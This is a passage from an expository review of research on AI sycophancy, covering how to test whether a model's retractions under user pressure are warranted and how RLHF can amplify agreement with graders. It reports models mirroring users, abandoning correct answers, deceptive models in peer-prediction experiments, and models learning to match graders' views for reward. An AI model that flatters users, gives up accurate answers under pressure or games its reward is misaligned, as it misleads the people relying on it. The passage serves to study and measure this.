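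A model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can also score above or below zero if its starting beliefs are poorly calibrated. In the guideline example, the model's belief would stay at 70% on average if 70% of the claims it rates at 70% were true. If only half are true, critical guidelines will appear more often, and its average belief will fall to about 68%. Overconfident first answers therefore lower the score, and underconfident ones raise it. Some of the entrenchment that He and colleagues found could be reasoning that rightly strengthened underconfident first answers, although the link with worse forecasts counts against this as the main explanation.

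Errors in measuring the starting belief cause a further problem, because that belief enters the formula twice. It is the quantity on the right of the equation, and it is also subtracted from the final belief to give the change. If the evaluator reads a starting belief of 70% as 80%, the start looks ten points too high and the change ten points too low. High readings then seem to be followed by retreats, even if the model never moved. If V is the variance of the true starting beliefs and N is the variance of independent measurement errors:

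measured M = (true M × V − N) / (V + N)

Suppose starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. V is then 0.04 and N is 0.01. A model with a true score of zero would appear to score −0.20, and an entrenched model with a true score of 0.10 would appear to score −0.12, so an evaluator could mistake its stubbornness for a habit of backing down. This kind of noise would have lowered the positive scores that He and colleagues reported, so it is unlikely to explain them.

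An evaluator can remove most of the bias by measuring the starting belief twice, in separate runs. They put one reading on the right side of the equation and use the other to calculate the change. In the example, the entrenched model would then score about 0.08, which is slightly too low but has the correct sign. This works only if the errors in the two readings are independent.

The choice of objections also affects the score. In tests such as SycEval, the tester always argues against the model's answer. A model that thinks a claim is likely therefore gets arguments against it, and a model that thinks it unlikely gets arguments for it, so even a sensible model could have a negative score. He and colleagues avoided this problem because the models in their experiments had no outside critic, but this means their results are about how models revise their own views, rather than how they concede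 to users.

The score can't be used to judge a single retraction, because it comes from fitting a line and one point isn't enough to fit one. The direction of a single change doesn't show whether it was right either, since becoming surer and backing down are both often right responses to evidence. Even judging a group of retractions takes a fairly large number of them. If starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and changes have one of 13, it takes about 170 independent questions for a score of 0.1 to reach twice its standard error.

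### Arguing each side in turn

A more direct test of a concession is to rerun the conversation with a user who takes the opposite side. If the model agrees both with a parent who says the antibiotics work and with one who says they don't, its agreement is poor evidence of whether they do.

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) use a test named llm-bias-bench, which covers 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion and wealth taxes to free will and vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who agrees with a claim, disagrees with it or is undecided, and talks to the model being tested for five turns. In one version the user keeps asking for the model's opinion, and in the other the user argues about the topic without ever asking for it. Another model then reads the conversation and classifies the final reply as agreeing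 with the claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage.

The researchers then sort each model's behaviour on each topic into nine classes, based on its verdicts for the three users. A model is mirroring if it supports the claim when talking to the user who favours it and rejects the claim when talking to the user who opposes it. Across 13 models, the median mirroring rate was 50.0% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and 78.9% when the user argued. In arguments, the rate ranged from 7.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. But Haiku 4.5 also had the highest rate of taking the opposite side from whichever user it was talking to, which is no better evidence of judgment than mirroring.

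Mirroring isn't always a fault, because the two users bring different arguments. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% chance, and one user offers only arguments in favour. If, by the model's estimate, those arguments are three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it's false, its probability should rise to 88%. If the other user offers equally strong arguments against the claim, its probability should fall to 44%, so the model could reasonably end up on opposite sides in the two conversations.

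Two results make this excuse less convincing. Some models mirrored the user even on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where a few turns of argument should hardly matter. Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong and weak arguers on topics where the model had taken a side when the user was undecided. Claude Opus 4.6 argued the model out of its position in 71.0% of conversations, and Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, did so in 58.6%. Better arguments apparently helped, but the models also gave way to the weaker arguer most of the time.

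An evaluator can apply this test to one retraction by replaying the conversation up to the objection and then arguing the other way. If the model gives way both times, there is reason to suspect that it would have conceded to almost any argument. One pair of conversations is not enough, though. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with the same settings, the verdicts matched in only 117, or 79%. Mirroring depends on two verdicts, so if each had an independent 79% chance of matching, both would match in only about 63% of repeats. The researchers advise treating verdicts on single topics as having an error margin of about 20%, and they use averages to compare models.

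A stricter version would give the model both users' arguments in each conversation and change only their order. In the example, the favourable and unfavourable arguments cancel out, so the model should return to 70% in either order. If it sided with whoever spoke last, different arguments could not be the reason, because both conversations contained the same ones.

### Showing the same answer as a rebuttal and as an option

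A test can also keep the arguments the same and change how they are presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions with known answers, then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In one condition, a user's follow-up message gave the conflicting answer and its full reasoning. In the second, the model saw both answers side by side and had to decide which was correct. About half of the original answers were right.

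Seven of the eight models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a rebuttal than when the answers appeared side by side, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. Llama 3.3 70B adopted it 86.0% of the time as a rebuttal and 56.5% side by side, and GPT-4.1 adopted it 36.2% and 26.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini adopted it significantly less often as a rebuttal (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

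Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could check which format led to better decisions. On average, the eight models gave up 66% of their wrong answers and 45% of their right ones after a rebuttal. In the side-by-side format, they gave up 56% and 31%. Rebuttals therefore raised the rate of good changes by 10 percentage points, but raised the rate of bad changes by 14.

The wording of a rebuttal had an even larger effect. The models adopted the other answer 24.1% of the time when a formal message gave only its letter, and 84.5% of the time when a casual message said that the answer "should be" that letter. Neither message contained any reasoning, but the formal one reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis, which probably explains part of the difference.

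The main comparison has a similar difference in wording. In the side-by-side condition, the model was instructed to analyse both lines of reasoning before choosing, while in the rebuttal condition it was instructed to reply with the letter of its final answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra analysis rather than from the absence of a user. An evaluator should use the same instructions in both conditions and show the two answers in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first or last.

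Of the tests described so far, this one is the easiest to apply to a particular retraction. Suppose a parent cites the Academy's guideline and the model withdraws its claim that the antibiotics help. The evaluator can show a fresh copy of the model both positions, each with its reasons, and ask which the evidence supports better. The evaluator should also allow the answer "neither", since the question is contested. If the model chooses the original claim in 18 of 20 runs, the retraction probably depended on conversational pressure, but if it chooses the revised position that often, the guideline was probably enough to change its answer.

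Even a clear result would show only what caused the retraction. Kim and Khashabi had to use the known answers to find out whether the retraction was an improvement. A model could prefer the withdrawal every time because it overrates guidelines. Removing the user can also remove evidence, so if the parent is a kidney specialist, the comparison should include that fact. With many retractions, the evaluator can measure how much more readily a model gives way in conversation, and whether this happens more with some kinds of user or objection.

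### Predicting what other models will say

Peer prediction compares a model with others, whereas the tests so far compare it with itself. Economists developed the method to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. It is based on the idea that an honest, informative answer should help someone guess what other well-informed people will say.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one of them (the target) is to have given its answer. It then sees another model's answer (the source) and estimates again. The source's score is the improvement in the prediction:

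score = log P(target's answer, given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the predictor gives the target's answer a 40% chance at first and 60% after reading the source's answer, the source earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chance falls to 20% instead, the source loses about 0.69. Every model takes each role in turn, and its score is its total from the turns as source. A proper scoring rule sets the predictor's reward.

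The method's theorem assumes that the models and the predictor share expectations about which answers the models will hold, including how one model's answer bears on another's. Under that assumption, no model can raise its expected score by misreporting its answer as long as all the others are honest, because a distorted answer can't carry more information about the other answers than the original did. When all the models are honest, each also gets an expected score at least as high as in any other stable arrangement.

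In the theorem, "honest" means that a model reports the answer it holds, even if that answer is false. If every model learned the same mistake from the same outdated review, their answers would predict each other very well. And if all the models swapped "they help" with "they do not help", and the predictor expected the swap, they would get exactly the same scores as if they had answered honestly.

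Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 generally earned higher scores than smaller ones. The researchers also told some models to give convincing false answers. The scores separated honest from deceptive models best when the predictor was much weaker than the models it scored, and they still separated them when the predictor was more than 100 times smaller. Models that graded the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

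The scores tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the scores resist deception better in scientific and technical subjects because of shared expectations. If this also explains the correlations, the scores will probably track accuracy poorly on contested questions, where people often disagree about what others will say and why.

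Suppose a model has found a serious flaw in the review behind most opinions about the antibiotics, and now concludes that they don't help. The predictor, which has no information about the flaw, assigns probability 0.6 to another model saying "they help". It would raise this to 0.8 after reading "they help" and lower it to 0.3 after reading "they do not help". The model that found the flaw assigns probability 0.9 to the others saying "they help", because they missed it. Its expected score is then about −0.57 for its honest answer and 0.19 for the popular one. The theorem rules out this situation by assuming shared expectations, but an evaluator of retractions would not want to penalise a model for finding an error before the others do.

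A second theorem relaxes the assumption. If there are many models and predictors, and their expectations are random draws from one population with limited disagreement, answering honestly is still approximately a model's best strategy. Suppose members' expectations about an answer differ by a factor of up to about 2.7, and one answer can change the probability of another by the same factor. For a question with three possible answers, the theorem then requires about 1,400 models and as many predictors to ensure with 95% probability that a model could gain no more than 0.1 in expected score by lying. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Today's leading models also come from a handful of companies and learn from much of the same text, so they are hardly random draws.

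Dishonest models can also outnumber honest ones. In one experiment with four copies of a model, the scores favoured the deceptive copies when there were two or more. A much smaller predictor did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

An evaluator could apply peer prediction to a retraction by scoring the original and revised answers against the same set of other models. A higher score for the revised answer would mean that it was more informative about the other models' answers. This would be weak evidence about any single retraction, because the correlation between score and correctness for individual answers was at most 0.19, and it was −0.16 with the largest predictor. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, and even their best direct grader reached only 0.24. Average scores over many questions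 can help rank models, but because they are relative, they can show that one model's retractions are more informative than another's without showing that either model's retractions are warranted.

### Coherently wrong

A common objection to all these tests is that a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, someone who is sure that a secret society runs the weather service can make every forecast fit the theory. Atwell and colleagues accept that consistency concerns a model's beliefs "whether correct or incorrect".

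Comparing a model's statements with each other can't settle whether the antibiotics help, so the objection is decisive if that is what the evaluator wants to know. But whether the retraction was warranted is a separate question, because a model can start from a poor estimate and still respond sensibly to a counterargument.

The objection is still serious for retractions, because the model also supplies the likelihoods. Suppose a model is 70% confident in the drugs when a parent says "I don't think that's right". If its likelihoods imply that parents say this nine times as often about false answers as about true ones, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 21%. The model has then given up its answer for almost no reason, but its numbers are consistent with Bayes' rule. Another model might be told about a large, well-run trial that found no benefit, rate that result as equally likely either way,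 and stay at 70%. It would also pass the comparison with Bayes' rule. A consistency test can't detect sycophancy or stubbornness that is already in the likelihoods.

An evaluator can make this harder by asking for the likelihoods for both possible objections before either arrives. A model that treats a parent's bare disagreement as strong evidence should treat bare agreement the same way. Graders can also check the likelihoods. Checking them should work for a parent's bare doubt, but less well for a disputed trial.

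An inconsistency is more informative than consistency because it shows that at least one of the model's statements is wrong, though not which one. If a model's numbers imply 75% but its answer is 90%, the answer may have shifted to agree with the user, or it may reflect a good assessment of the trial while the stated likelihoods are wrong. The evaluator has to read the model's stated reasons, and repeat the questions to rule out noise.

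The evidence that consistent models are also more accurate is mixed. He and colleagues found a link in forecasting but did not demonstrate one for papers. Peer prediction worked well in mathematics but poorly in the humanities. The link seems weakest for the kinds of questions where evaluators most need a substitute for an answer key.

A model that never changes its answers or its confidence in them can pass most of these tests. Its Martingale Score is zero, it doesn't mirror its users' views, and it chooses the same answer whether it is shown a rebuttal or two answers side by side. The comparison with Bayes' rule detects the problem only if the model's own output indicates that some of the evidence should have changed its confidence. To detect such a model, an evaluator has to give it an objection strong enough that it should change its answer.

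## Whether a model can resist pressure and still accept good corrections

Many tests of whether a model backs down use only bad objections and take off a mark each time it does, so a model that never changes its answer gets full marks.

A better test also includes good objections. Selectivity is the share of supported corrections a model accepts minus the share of unsupported ones it accepts. A correction is supported here if it comes with evidence that warrants the change. The table gives invented figures for three models.

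| Model | Accepts supported corrections | Accepts unsupported corrections | Score for resisting unsupported ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Nearly always gives way | 95% | 90% | 10% | 5 points |
| Weighs the objection | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

If the evaluator only penalises concessions, a model that never concedes scores best, even though it is no more responsive to evidence than a model that always concedes. Both have a selectivity of zero.

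Selectivity gives the two rates equal weight, which may not suit real conversations. If only 5 of every 100 objections are supported, the model that weighs objections rejects 1 supported objection and accepts 19 unsupported ones, making 20 mistakes, while the stubborn model makes only 5. At these rates, weighing objections produces fewer mistakes only if more than a fifth of them are supported. An evaluator should therefore publish both rates, so that readers can apply them to the objections their own users raise.

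Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice items built from 272 questions. The simulated user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a wrong answer. The test also measures "correction selectivity", which is whether an assistant accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The assistants varied widely, and Sinha found that willingness to update did not by itself make an assistant selective.

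Sinha's measure depends on whether a suggestion is correct, but on a contested question an evaluator can judge only whether it is supported.

### Resisting users and ignoring experts

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models that resist users also resist better sources. They asked two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. Experts, textbooks and groups of independent sources swayed the models far more often than the user did. The user swayed them more often than a friend or stranger who made the same claim.

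The models also followed a source more often if the prompt described it as right 90% of the time, rather than 50% or 20%. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

In another experiment, researchers told the models either that the user would see their answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. The models had understood the instructions, since they could use them in a side task where the best choice depended on who received the reply. Trying to please a user who will see the answer therefore seems to explain little of the deference, although training on users' approval could still have created the habit.

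The researchers then compared how often each model adopted a suggestion from a user and from a credible source. This time, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

If the two halves count equally in these averages, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Opus 5 would easily beat Sonnet 5 on a test that only penalised giving way to users, but its two rates differed by just 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may sometimes have had good reason to reject an expert, because a capable model can check many of these answers itself, but that doesn't justify its rejections on questions it had got wrong.

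Telling models not to be sycophantic also made them less likely to follow credible sources, even though the researchers' instructions mentioned only the user. The more an instruction reduced agreement with users, the more it tended to reduce agreement with sources, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four leading models.

To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues removed weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples of each model yielding to a user and estimated how much each weight contributed to those replies. They then set 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million, sparing those that mattered most for ordinary answers.

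On new questions, Llama then gave way to a user's follow-up challenge 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. General abilities remained largely intact, but both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when the source was right. In log-odds, the removal weakened the effect of a user's wrong claim on Llama by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's correct claim by 53%. In Qwen, the user's wrong claim lost more of its effect, 42% compared with 25% for the source's correct claim.

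The researchers also selected weights using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. Between 30% and 39% of these weights were also among those they had selected for sycophancy. The overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, and about 1% when they selected weights for recalling facts. Sycophancy and following a reliable source therefore rely on some of the same weights, but apparently not all of them.

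### What training against sycophancy does

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied the same problem in training. They defined "unsupported yielding" as dropping a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?", and "rational updating" as correcting a wrong answer after reading a note that contains supporting evidence. They measured both in four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions.

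Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded in 70.5% of cases on average and updated in 60.7%. Qwen3 8B yielded in 17.1% and updated in 53.7%. All four models updated less often when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion; Llama's rate, for example, fell to 53.9%. A parent who accurately paraphrases a guideline may therefore persuade a model less than the guideline would.

The researchers then trained each model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. One version of the training rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, another rewarded accepting evidence, and a third rewarded both. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

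| Training | Questions | Change in yielding | Change in updating | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −20.8 |
| Accept evidence | Mathematics | +11.7 | +15.0 | +3.3 |
| Both | Mathematics | +11.1 | +7.3 | −3.8 |
| Resist pressure | Little-known people and works | −41.9 | +9.6 | +51.5 |
| Both | Little-known people and works | −46.9 | +13.5 | +60.4 |

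On fact-checking questions, training a model to resist pressure made it yield less but also made it much worse at using evidence, so an evaluator who measured only yielding would have judged the training a success. On questions about little-known people and works, the same kind of training improved both resistance to pressure and use of evidence. Across all four models and sets of questions, training on both goals improved both in 9 of 16 cases.

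Ma and colleagues also found that the neurons and attention heads behind yielding and updating overlapped substantially. Attention heads are the parts of a model that control which earlier words affect the next one. The directions in the model's internal activity associated with the two behaviours were positively aligned. Adjusting these directions to separate them brought modest gains that varied by model.

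An older result suggests that anti-sycophancy training can make models reject most corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user suggest the right answer. Three small models given a standard form of anti-sycophancy training accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions.

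However, the user offered no evidence and added "I am not sure", so a model that rejected the correct suggestions was not necessarily ignoring good reasons. The result is still a concern, because a correct hint should prompt a model to recheck its answer and find the mistake.

### Giving the model room to think again

Whether a model finds its mistake depends partly on how long its reply can be. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open-weight models multiple-choice questions and then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply of up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before giving a final answer.

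Qwen3 4B was given the same questions and the same challenge from the user at two reply lengths. With 96 tokens for its reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies, a drop that could be due to chance, and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones.

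Lee gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when *a* is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3 4B, that break-even point was 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. Its initial accuracy was about 66%, so the challenge lowered its accuracy with short replies and raised it with long ones. A model that starts with more right answers can lose more of them, so the same challenge can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

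When asked "Are you sure?", a model may recheck its work and find good reason to retract its answer, as in the earlier case of a trial that did not exist. An evaluator who counts every change after a challenge that offers no new evidence or argument as sycophancy would penalise these corrections.

### Comparing results from different tests

Lee's result means that two tests can rank the same models differently because one cuts off their replies. When OLMo 2 7B had to answer immediately, it never changed its answer, so a test that demands a single letter would have made it look completely firm. When it could reply in full, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

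The wording of the objection matters as well. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models on 240 short moral stories. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. In some versions the user asserted the opposite verdict, and in others only questioned the model's.

Ranking ten of the models by how much an objection raised their rate of changing verdicts gave almost unrelated orders for a fairly confident opposing opinion and a mild challenge, with an average correlation of −0.01. The opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate by 38.1 percentage points, while the challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13.1 points and the challenge 21.7. The two rankings were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no.

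The same rate of changing answers can also reflect different behaviour. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out the calculation again after an objection, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 seldom showed any work before giving way to an opposing opinion, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

An evaluator can't conclude that one model is more sycophantic than another from scores on two different tests. Both models need to face the same objections, with the same answer format and reply limit, and each needs a control conversation with no objection. Where the answers are known, the evaluator also needs to measure separately how often each model corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

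### Why the trade-off is not fixed

Suppose a model scores the strength of each objection and accepts the objection if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores average 0 for unsupported objections and 1 for supported ones, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts 69% of supported objections and 31% of unsupported ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 reduces these shares to 31% and 7%. The model then resists pressure better, but its selectivity, the difference between the two shares, falls from 38 percentage points to 24.

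The model could instead get better at telling supported objections from unsupported ones. If its impressions of supported objections averaged 2, a threshold of 1.5 would let it accept 69% of them and still only 7% of the unsupported ones. The instructions that Shapira and colleagues tried seem to have acted mostly like a higher threshold. To make the model better at both resisting pressure and accepting good corrections, a method has to help it tell the two kinds of objection apart.

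Beigi and colleagues developed such a method, called SMART. It generates many lines of reasoning and trains the model to prefer steps that bring it closer to the correct answer. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B was right 50.3% of the time when users made mistaken claims, compared with 21.6% after the standard anti-sycophancy training. It also accepted 79.6% of correct suggestions, up from 46.7%.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, made models better at both resisting pressure and accepting good corrections, without further training. Their method asks the model to quote the parts of a prompt that apply pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. It then reduces the influence of the pressure on the model's answer and increases that of the information.

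In the researchers' hardest test, the user endorsed one wrong answer and an accompanying passage supported another. The method raised the share of replies that followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2% and cut the share that followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%. Its selectivity depended heavily on which words were adjusted. On a measure like the one in this section, the method scored 54.1 points, but only 11.8 when the researchers adjusted the same number of random words.

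The passages in that test were deliberately false, and the model earned credit for following them. The experiment therefore tested whether a model used a document, not whether it could judge the document's reliability. A model could become better at ignoring users while still too readily accepting anything that looked like a reference.

Lee offers another reason to doubt a fixed trade-off between firmness and openness. Some of the apparent conflict may come from testing models without letting them reason fully. When Qwen3 4B had to answer without reasoning, changing its internal activity stopped it from abandoning any right answers, but also cut its rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee also found that one internal signal helped predict both behaviours when replies were cut short, but not when the model could finish its reasoning.

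These improvements show that developers can make a model resist pressure without making it stubborn. But they came from open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, so they don't establish that the same methods would make the leading models more selective.

### What carries over to contested questions

Almost all of these studies used questions with known answers. The closest comparison with less clear-cut questions comes from medicine. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, now superseded, on diagnosing 897 patients from case reports and answering 1,000 research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". A simulated user then objected four times, moving from mild confusion to open scepticism. The table shows the share of first answers that the models kept through all four objections.

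| Model | Open-ended diagnoses | Yes, no or maybe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 14.3% |

Nine of the ten models, all but Haiku 4.5, kept more of their answers on the open-ended cases than on the research questions. The scoring could explain much of this gap, though models may also be firmer when several answers are plausible. A diagnosis counted as changed only if the new reply contradicted it, so a model could add a second possibility or express more doubt without being marked as changing its answer, whereas on the research questions even moving from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change.

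An open-ended question also may not be contested. Each case report had a recorded diagnosis, and the doctors may have been sure of it. Kim and colleagues counted every change as sycophancy, whether or not the first answer was right. On the research questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, whereas a selective model would abandon a larger share of its wrong answers. Some of that difference may come from models that started with "maybe" and kept that answer.

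Huang and Zhang's moral stories are closer to contested questions because the researchers didn't treat any verdict as correct. They asked each model for its verdict up to 21 times to see how consistent its answers were. An opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own answers were fairly evenly split than when they all agreed. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's answers were most split, the opinion raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 91.7 points, compared with 25.5 points across all stories. Average scores from easy questions could therefore greatly understate how often a model gives in to pressure on contested ones.

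But some of that extra movement is reasonable. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 52%, and a user's disagreement is 1.2 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 47%, which changes the model's verdict from "true" to "false". The same objection would lower a probability of 95% to only 94%. The objection has the same weight in both cases, so a changed verdict on a close question is weak evidence of sycophancy. The evaluator should record probabilities instead of verdicts.

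It is also harder to separate pressure from evidence. A parent might write, "Our doctor says the Academy is against these antibiotics, so you must be wrong." The message contains pressure, a report of one doctor's opinion and a reference to a real guideline. A method that suppresses everything that sounds like pressure could remove some of the evidence, and one that accepts every reference could give the guideline too much weight.

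An evaluator can measure selectivity on the antibiotics question without deciding whether the drugs help. The model answers in two separate conversations, starting from the same probability. The parent only disagrees in one and supplies the guideline in the other. Graders estimate beforehand how much each message should change the model's confidence. With the invented likelihood ratios used earlier, a model that starts at 70% should fall to about 66% after the disagreement alone and 54% after the guideline.

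The two responses should then differ by about 12 points, and a larger difference would not be better. A model that stayed at 70% after the disagreement and dropped to 10% after the guideline would have a difference of 60 points, but it would have overreacted to the guideline. An evaluator can reasonably reward the highest selectivity on questions with known answers, but on contested ones the evaluator has to compare each change with the strength of the evidence, and include some objections that favor the drugs and some that oppose them.

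## How training can teach a model to concede to its grader's current view

Developers grade models to train them as well as to test them. In training, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give high-scoring answers more often. On a contested question, the grader has no answer key and may score answers by personal opinion. The model can then learn to give up any answer that conflicts with that opinion.

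### What a reward for agreement teaches

Suppose 100 graders take turns scoring answers about a disputed claim X. Each gives 1 point to an answer that matches their own view and 0 to any other. If 60 of them believe X, a model earns 0.6 points on average by asserting X and 0.4 by denying it. If the number of believers later falls to 45, asserting X earns 0.45 and denying it earns 0.55. Denying X now scores higher, although the model has received no new evidence about X.

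If graders give one point when the model's last answer matches their own view, and 45 of 100 graders believe X while the other 55 believe X is false, a model that has asserted X gains 0.1 points on average by denying it after an objection. The gain is the same whether the user cites a large trial or just complains. A partial retraction such as "the evidence is mixed" scores zero because it matches neither view.

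A model can earn even more by working out which view its grader holds. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are also graders, and users often reveal their opinions when they object. The last row of the table is for a model that guesses the grader's view correctly nine times out of ten.

| What the model does | Average reward if 60 of 100 believe X | Average reward if 45 of 100 believe X |
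|---|---|---|
| Always asserts X | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Always denies X | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Guesses the grader's view and matches it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Scoring the model against a later verdict with a proper scoring rule rewards it for stating the probability its evidence supports instead of matching its graders. Suppose that probability is 70% for X. The model's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.27 if it states 45% to match the graders. Those figures don't depend on how many graders believe X. If 15 graders changed their minds because of a new trial, the model should still adjust its probability, but only as much as the trial's evidence supports.

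Scoring the model against the later verdict matters more than the choice of formula. If developers applied the Brier score to the graders' current opinions, the model would score best by stating 60%, then 45% once opinion had shifted. But developers can't wait years for a verdict on every training example, so they are tempted to use the opinions they can get now.

### How training can amplify a small bias

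In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to score highly with the reward model while keeping it close to its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this process makes a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

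If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each reply is:

new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

Here r is the reply's reward, β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. Then:

change in the share of agreeing replies = Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

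The covariance is positive if, among the starting model's replies, the agreeing ones tend to have larger values of e^(βr). This is the condition under which training increases agreement. If p is the share of agreeing replies at the start, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing replies and m₀ is its average among correcting ones, the formula becomes:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Suppose every agreeing reply has a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting reply, and β is 5. The table shows the effect on three models that start with different habits.

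| Agreeing replies before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 73% |

Training hardly changes a model that almost always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. That factor is largest when the model corrects the user half the time. Models' answers to contested questions are often split, as Huang and Zhang found with moral stories, so a biased reward should do the most harm on those questions.

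When training optimizes weakly for reward, only the average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average than corrections. When it optimizes strongly, a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while 95% of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and 5% have a reward of 3, for an average of 0.15. If 30% of replies agree before training, that share falls to 29% with β at 0.1. With β at 2, it rises to 77%, because strong optimization makes the few agreeing replies with a reward of 3 much more common.

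The bias enters the reward through the comparisons. Reward models commonly assume the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two replies' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = log(P ÷ (1 − P))

P is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing reply. If P is 55%, the difference is 0.2, as in the table. So a preference this slight can raise the share of agreeing replies from 30% to 54%.

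Itai Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing replies get the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log odds is positive. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing replies with the same correction. They choose each of the first nine 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 2% of the time. The average of the log odds is then slightly negative, and gentle training would reduce agreement.

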